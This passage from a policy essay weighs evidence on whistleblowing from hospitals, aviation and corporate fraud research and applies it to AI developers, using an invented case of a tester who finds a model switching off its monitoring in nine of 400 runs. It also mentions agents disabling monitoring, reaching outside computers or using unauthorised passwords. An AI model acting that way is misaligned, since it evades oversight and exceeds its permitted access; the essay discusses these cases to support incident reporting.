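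Many NHS staff are still wary of speaking up. In the 2024 NHS staff survey, which more than 770,000 people answered, about 71% said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice. About 62% felt safe speaking up about anything that concerned them, but slightly under half were confident that their organisation would address such a concern. Staff distinguish between whether it is safe to speak up and whether doing so will help, and the NHS does worse on the second.

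### Why few reports can mean silence

In 1996 Amy Edmondson, who later defined psychological safety, published *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a study of eight nursing units at two hospitals. She compared the units' medication errors with nurses' answers to a questionnaire about their teams and managers. Units with better-rated managers had higher rates of detected errors, though she had expected better-led teams to make fewer errors. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest.

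Edmondson suspected that the better-led teams were more willing to report mistakes. She sent in a researcher who knew neither the error rates nor the questionnaire results. He found that nurses in some units discussed errors openly, while nurses in others expected blame and kept quiet. The open units tended to be those with more detected errors. Eight units make a small sample, and differences in the patients could account for some of the gap, but the result exposes a problem with any count of reports:

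reports = errors × share of errors that people report

If one unit makes 20 errors and reports 90% of them, and another makes 40 and reports 20%, the first files 18 reports and the second files eight. An executive who rewarded the unit with fewer reports would reward the more dangerous one and teach the other to keep quiet about its errors.

The number of reports also depends on the amount of activity. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic. Other changes are harder to interpret. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) describes a fall in monthly reports to a programme for charter operators, from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Pilots may have made fewer errors or just reported fewer of them.

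AI companies' incident figures have the same weakness. By October 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activities, far more than Anthropic had publicly named. But the totals depend on how many agents each company ran, what those agents could access and how hard the company searched, so a developer that never looks through its old transcripts can report zero incidents.

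### What AI companies have

Each of these methods depends on something outside the company:

| Method | What it needs | At AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports of mistakes and hazards, as at NASA | An independent recipient with no power to punish, and enough reporters to hide each one | No shared recipient. Anthropic's staff can talk to METR, but the company invited METR and sets the terms |
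| Enforced freedom to raise concerns, as in nuclear power | A regulator that can inspect workplaces and stop operations | California and the EU can impose penalties. No US regulator licenses frontier models or stations inspectors at developers |
| A duty to tell those harmed, as in English hospitals | An agreed threshold of harm and a regulator that prosecutes | No general duty. OpenAI has promised to notify affected organisations immediately |
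| Comparison of error rates, as in Edmondson's study | A shared definition of an error and a count of total activity | Neither. SB 53 defines only very serious incidents |

The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports, which makes it the closest thing to a shared recipient for reports from across the AI industry. But it also enforces the rules for developers, so it combines the roles of collecting reports and enforcing rules, which the FAA chose to separate in 1976. This matters less to engineers than it did to pilots, because the AI Office punishes companies rather than their staff, and engineers mostly fear their employers.

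NASA's bargain is hard to copy in AI. Pilots report their mistakes partly because the FAA might otherwise suspend their licences. AI engineers have no licence to suspend, so a regulator has no personal penalty to waive. An AI version would have to offer something else, such as a binding promise from employers not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake reported within ten days. Staff at OpenAI might well want that promise in writing after the October dismissals there.

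Anonymity would also be harder to protect. NASA can hide one pilot among the thousands who file reports each month. If six people could read the logs in which Ines, the tester in the invented case, found the nine odd runs, deleting her name would still leave her manager with only six suspects. The recipient could wait and combine her report with similar ones from other companies, but a delay would be dangerous if her manager planned to widen the model's access the following week.

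### The objection that AI has no settled standards

Some people doubt that these systems can work for AI. Aviation built its rules on decades of crashes, and AI developers have no comparable record of accidents. Everyone can agree that a pilot missed her assigned altitude by 400 feet, and a nurse can see that a patient got twice the prescribed dose. Ines's nine runs are much harder to classify, because experts disagree about which AI behaviour is dangerous. A regulator that required companies to report every "unsafe" output might receive millions of useless reports.

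The objection is strongest against penalties. The NRC could set a deadline for inspecting nozzles because engineers understood what a cracked nozzle might do. Nobody can yet say with similar confidence how many times in 400 a model may switch off its monitoring before the developer should stop using it. A legislature that picked a number now might well pick a bad one, and companies would then aim only to meet it.

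This objection is weaker against collecting reports. NASA accepts any incident that someone thinks worth reporting, however minor it seems, and its analysts sort the reports afterwards. In 2025, aviation still had no standard measure of when aircraft were "too close". The lack of one did real harm, but pilots and controllers had still been able to describe the danger near Reagan National for years.

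AI companies could also start by reporting events that people can recognise without agreeing on how dangerous they are, such as an agent disabling its monitoring, reaching a computer outside its test or using a password nobody had given it. Developers already keep transcripts of much of what their agents do, so they could count these events per million runs, which would allow fairer comparisons than totals. They would have to agree on the definitions and let an outsider check how they searched the transcripts.

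Robinson's worry about waiting to learn from accidents also applies here. In 1974, a crew narrowly missed the mountain six weeks before TWA 514 hit it, but only one airline learned of the near miss. A body that took confidential reports from every AI developer could pass one developer's warning to the others before the next break-in.

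## Corporate fraud: what research shows about protection and rewards

A company that falsifies its accounts wants to hide it, whereas a pilot who climbs past her assigned altitude has usually made an honest mistake. Economists have studied whistleblowing on fraud closely because the resulting lawsuits, fines and payouts leave records they can count. Their work is the best evidence available on whether protecting or paying whistleblowers exposes more wrongdoing.

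### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They started from shareholder lawsuits, discarded those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed the problem. In 64 cases the company did so itself, typically after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the SEC 7%.

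Employees did well because they come across evidence in their normal work, whereas the SEC has to look for it. The 17% is probably too low, because the researchers credited only whoever raised the alarm first. They didn't count Sherron Watkins, the executive widely known as the Enron whistleblower, because *The Wall Street Journal*'s Texas edition had already raised it. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the case may appear in the data as the reporter's discovery.

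Employees exposed a larger share of cases in a newer source. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so they exposed about 24% of all cases. The members chose which cases to submit, so this isn't a random sample of fraud.

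In 90% of these cases, staff had stolen or misused the company's resources, and only 6% involved false financial statements. Companies usually welcome reports of theft by their staff. They are less likely to welcome a report from Ines, the tester in the invented case, because she is objecting to something her manager wants to do. Her position is closer to that of the employees in the older study, whose companies were themselves accused of fraud.

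### What happens to whistleblowers

Dyck and colleagues found that 10 of the 27 employees who exposed a fraud had hidden their identity. Of the 17 who gave their names, 14 said they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The often-quoted figure of 82% describes only these 17 people, in some of the largest scandals of the period.

A much larger study draws on the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep part of the money recovered. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, obtained a list of 5,138 such lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 and the court documents for 1,926 of them. Employees alleged some form of retaliation in about 79% of cases, and in more than a third they said that the company had fired them. These are claims by people who were suing,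 and employees whose companies had handled a complaint well would have had little reason to sue.

The rate is lower among employees in general. NAVEX, a company that sells hotline systems, cites a 2024 survey by the Institute of Business Ethics in which 46% of those who raised concerns said they had suffered disadvantage or retaliation. No comparable figure exists for AI companies, but a researcher who opposes a major launch probably runs a greater risk than someone who reports a colleague's false expenses.

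Studies disagree more about the long-term damage. Dyck and colleagues report that many whistleblowers had to change industry, and often town, to escape harassment. Dey and colleagues found less damage among 89 whistleblowers they located on a professional networking site. On average, these people had a new job within about a year, and 52% of the new jobs were as good as the old one or better. But people whose careers have collapsed are less likely to keep an online profile.

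Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with co-workers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, even ten years after they sued. However, the researchers used the median income of each person's neighbourhood because they couldn't see anyone's pay, so a whistleblower who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would show no loss. In a shorter article, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, they add that the losses fell mostly on ordinary employees, while middle and senior managers did not appear to lose much.

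Outsiders who depend on a company's goodwill can suffer too. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out in another way. An AI developer that dislikes METR's findings could likewise choose another evaluator next time.

### How rarely claims succeed under Sarbanes-Oxley

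Few employees won compensation in the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the law that protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of decisions and found that officials at the Department of Labor ruled for the employee in 3.6% of cases. The department's judges ruled for 6.5% of the employees who appealed to them.

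Those rates leave out settlements, so they understate how many people received something. Some of the claims were surely weak, but many employees lost on technical grounds, such as missing the 90-day deadline for complaints. Congress extended that deadline to 180 days in 2010.

Even a strong claim can take more than a decade. The bank UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a research strategist, in 2012, after he complained that colleagues were pressing him to skew his reports. A jury awarded him about $900,000. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour, holding that an employee need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The following year an appeals court threw out the verdict because of a separate flaw in the jury instructions.

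Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the act's protections led employees to expose more fraud. Their data ended only about two years after the act passed, which is too soon to be sure. But employees seldom manage to enforce these protections, so few would find them reassuring.

### Do people report more when they have less to lose?

It is hard to test whether protection works by comparing places with strong and weak laws, because those places differ in many other ways. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) avoided this problem by studying large increases in unemployment benefits, which are unrelated to whistleblowing but reduce the financial loss from losing a job. If fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, complaints should rise when benefits do.

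Employees did send the government more reports about unsafe workplaces. Inspectors also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were well founded. The effect was strongest at firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. This supports the explanation, since workers who already felt safe would have had little reason to change their behaviour.

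An earlier abstract of the research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that complaints would rise by 36.9% if a law completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs. This is an extrapolation, because no law has achieved that. The estimate also implies that much of the silence has causes other than fear of losing a job, which could include doubt that anyone will act.

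These complaints concerned workplace safety, not fraud, which makes them more relevant to AI in one respect. Like Ines, a worker who reports a missing guard rail is warning about an accident that may never happen. But the worker's complaint goes to an agency with inspectors and written standards. According to *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints*, employee complaints trigger more than half of that agency's inspections.

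The size of the penalty for retaliation also seems to matter. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that statutes against retaliatory firing made workplaces safer only when employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. California's fines for retaliation are too small to count as strong penalties, so deterrence there has to come mostly from the threat of damages.

Promises from employers may do even less. In an experiment by James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault, reported in the magazine CFO, a hypothetical auditing firm's explicit assurances against retaliation had the opposite of the intended effect, perhaps because they reminded people that retaliation was possible. A promise in a policy is poor evidence that staff feel safe, though one hypothetical case doesn't show that companies should stop banning retaliation.

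### Busy hotlines and fewer lawsuits

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million internal whistleblowing reports from NAVEX, whose reporting tool Anthropic also uses. Among otherwise similar companies, those that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements and government fines. When the number of reports was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a company and the average), companies had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years.

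One explanation is that companies hear about problems early and fix them. Another is that well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws, in which case setting up a hotline at a badly run company would achieve little. The data can't fully separate the two explanations, but like Edmondson's study of hospital units, they are evidence against treating many reports as a sign of trouble.

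A hotline also captures only some of the concerns that staff raise. Among whistleblowers in ACFE's 2026 fraud survey who did not use a formal channel, 32% went first to their direct supervisor. A company that counts only hotline reports will miss these conversations, and so will any researcher who relies on its figures.

### How rewards work under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act dates from 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army. Today, a whistleblower files her lawsuit under the Act in secret, and the Justice Department investigates, often for about two years, before the company officially learns of the suit. If the department joins the suit and it succeeds, the whistleblower receives 15–25% of the money recovered. If the department declines, she can continue alone and receive 25–30% of any money recovered.

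Three of the whistleblowers in the study by Dyck and colleagues received rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though they waited between five and ten years. The researchers also tested whether money matters by comparing health care, where the government pays many of the bills and the law therefore often makes rewards available, with other industries. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. The gap remained after they allowed for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had.

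Health care may still differ from other industries in unmeasured ways. Nurses and doctors, for example, may feel a professional duty to report fraud that harms patients. Dey and colleagues' design is better at ruling this out. Between 1994 and 2007, three federal appeals courts made rulings that increased what whistleblowers in their regions could expect to receive. One ruling let whistleblowers raise their claims for damages as a case went on. The researchers compared the number of lawsuits in those regions, before and after each ruling, with the number elsewhere.

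Courts in the affected regions received 6.9% more lawsuits. But the rulings changed the size of existing rewards, and introducing rewards where none existed might have a bigger effect. The study also leaves out about 2,500 lawsuits from the period that were still secret.

### False reports and bypassed managers

Critics worry that rewards attract people with weak or invented claims. Fewer than 30% of the lawsuits in Dey and colleagues' data ended in a settlement, so companies and officials do spend a lot of time on claims that come to nothing. But larger rewards don't seem to have made this worse. After the three rulings, the Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5% longer and joined more cases, and a higher share of cases ended in settlements. Dyck and colleagues similarly found a lower share of frivolous shareholder suits in health care than in other industries.

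The evidence from the three rulings is weaker than it looks, because one of them also limited the Justice Department's power over settlements in cases it had not joined. The department may have joined more cases to keep control of them, and cases it joins are more likely to settle. Some of the improvement could have come from the department joining more cases rather than from better tips.

Another objection to rewards is that they encourage workers to go straight to the government with problems their managers could have fixed. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had complained internally before suing. This fits the SEC's finding that most of its award winners in 2021 had first reported internally. Neither result covers problems that companies solved after an internal complaint, since those never reached a court or the SEC.

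Rewards might also change how managers behave. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a mathematical model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan. In the model, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to a regulator. The manager tells the worker when rewards are moderate, but withholds the information when they are very large because the manager expects the worker to report the defect. As a result, it may never get fixed.

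The model is not backed by data, but AI companies already have a legitimate reason to restrict what staff can see, because they fear spies and competitors. A manager who wanted to hide a safety problem could cite security, and few people would question it. This is some reason to be careful with very large awards in AI, but less reason to reject modest ones.

### The SEC's award programme

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended rewards to securities law. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects if their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In the year to September 2024, it awarded about $255 million to 47 people, an average of $5.4 million each. A few large awards account for much of the total.

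It received almost 25,000 tips in the same year, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Excluding theirs, there were about 230 tips for every award. A good tip has a better chance than this, because many tips are vague or concern nothing illegal, but the chance is still small. Awards usually arrive years after the tip.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied whether the programme prevents fraud. Some companies already faced a similar threat before 2010, because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws rewarded people who exposed fraud against those funds. Berger and Lee compared them with companies for which the threat was new. They estimated that Dodd-Frank made accounting fraud 12–22% less likely at the newly exposed companies. Deterrence is hard to measure because researchers can observe only the frauds that somebody detects. If companies responded to the programme by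 hiding fraud more carefully, the data would look the same as if fraud had fallen.

Dodd-Frank also shows how a badly drafted law can push employees to report outside their company. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An employee who is fired after telling only her manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, which has weaker remedies. Lawyers therefore have good reason to advise clients to contact the SEC before they talk to anyone at work, regardless of the size of any award.

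### Public disapproval

In a laboratory experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, published in 2020, money made people significantly more likely to report fraud and did not substantially weaken their other motives. The concern was that rewards could discourage people who want to do the right thing and don't want others to think they did it for money. Participants could report a fraud that benefited their firm at the public's expense. The researchers varied whether reporters received money and whether other participants could express approval or disapproval.

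The prospect of public judgement encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm the fraud did, but discouraged it when the public knew less about that harm. The participants were students playing for small sums, with no careers or friendships at risk, so the experiment is weak evidence of how strong these effects are in real companies. The result is still worrying for AI staff, because few members of the public could tell why nine odd runs in 400 might matter.

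### An award against an engineer's pay

The sums that would persuade a hospital clerk may do little for an AI engineer. Suppose each of them is deciding whether to report a violation, and that:

- the chance of dismissal after a report is 40%, a little above the rate in the False Claims Act cases;
- whoever loses her job spends a year without pay and then finds an equivalent one;
- the clerk would lose $50,000 in salary, and the engineer $250,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares she has not yet earned;
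- legal protection, where it exists, gives a dismissed employee a 30% chance of recovering everything she lost;
- an award, where one exists, is 20% of a $15 million penalty, or $3 million, and each of them has a 5% chance of receiving it.

The engineer's shares equal two years of grants for someone whose total pay is $550,000, which is close to the median that Ganz and Koch cite for engineers at Anthropic. Without protection or an award, her expected loss is 40% of $850,000, or $340,000. The award's expected value to either of them is 5% of $3 million, or $150,000. This is close to the $140,000 that Dey and colleagues estimate a whistleblower can expect under the False Claims Act.

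| | Engineer | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| No protection and no award | −$340,000 | −$20,000 |
| Protection only | −$238,000 | −$14,000 |
| Award only | −$190,000 | +$130,000 |
| Protection and award | −$88,000 | +$136,000 |

The award turns the clerk's small expected loss into a large expected gain, but the engineer loses money on average even with both protection and an award. If her employer could also cancel $2 million in vested equity, about as much as Daniel Kokotajlo had at stake when he left OpenAI, her expected loss without protection or an award would be $1.14 million.

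The 30% chance of compensation is a generous assumption. At the 3.6% rate from the early Sarbanes-Oxley decisions, protection would reduce the engineer's expected loss by only about $12,000. Preventing the dismissal would help her much more. If the law made employers cautious enough to cut the chance of dismissal from 40% to 20%, her expected loss with protection would fall from $238,000 to $119,000. With the award as well, she could expect to gain $31,000.

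These figures leave out legal fees, tax and years of waiting, which make reporting less attractive. They also leave out the wish to prevent harm, which must be strong in some people. Dyck and colleagues were more surprised that some employees talk at all than that most stay silent.

### What carries over to AI

The finding that employees notice problems first should apply to AI companies at least as well as to banks and hospitals. Auditors, short sellers and journalists, who can read published accounts, also detect fraud. Outsiders have nothing equivalent to read about a model that a company uses only internally.

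Rewards are harder to transfer because they depend on a penalty. In the invented case, the danger Ines has found may break no law. If so, there is no penalty to share and only the first two rows of the table apply to her. Even those rows apply only if some law protects her report. California's SB 53 creates violations but offers no awards. Even a guaranteed 30% share of its maximum civil penalty of $1 million would be $300,000, which is less than the engineer's expected loss without protection.

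Existing awards could still cover some AI cases. Under securities law, Ines could earn an award for exposing a false statement to investors about the company's monitoring. A developer that sold a model to the government on false assurances about its safety might be sued under the False Claims Act. Both laws would reward her for exposing the false statement, not for warning about the model, so she could not earn an award if the company had made no assurances about its monitoring or the model's safety.

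The evidence in fraud cases is also different. In 112 of the 152 cases that outsiders or employees exposed, Dyck and colleagues found a "smoking gun", their term for clear evidence of who had detected the fraud. The fraud itself usually leaves invoices, bank transfers and false entries that an auditor can compare with what really happened. Ines's logs are good evidence of what the model did, but not of how much harm it might do.

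Success can make this worse, because if Ines persuades a regulator and the company withdraws the model, nobody can show that a disaster would otherwise have happened. A whistleblower who exposes a $50 million overcharge can point to the money. An AI award scheme would therefore have to pay for something an agency can judge at the time, such as an accurate report that told the agency something new and led it to demand a change. The scheme could pay fixed sums, which would also avoid the huge awards that might tempt managers to withhold information.

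Such awards would arrive too late to affect urgent decisions. In the 2026 fraud survey, the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Investigations under the False Claims Act then take years. Ines has a week, so she needs someone who can act on her report within days much more than she needs a share of a penalty in 2031.

The lesson that transfers most easily to AI companies is to make retaliation less costly for whistleblowers, because this doesn't require anyone to decide whether they are right about the model. Ordinary unemployment benefits would replace only a small part of an engineer's pay. A fund that covered lost salary and equity while a claim was pending would come closer to what Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied. Ganz and Koch report that the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Karl Koch runs, already offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers, but few charities could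 replace $850,000 for one engineer, let alone for several.

All these studies cover only wrongdoing that somebody detected. In later work, the economists who studied the 216 frauds tried to estimate how much had stayed hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to scrutinise the old accounts. The economists used the additional fraud that came to light at those companies to estimate that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected. AI has had no such natural experiment. The closest so far is the search of old transcripts that OpenAI and Anthropic began after the Hugging Face attack, but each company searched its own transcripts.
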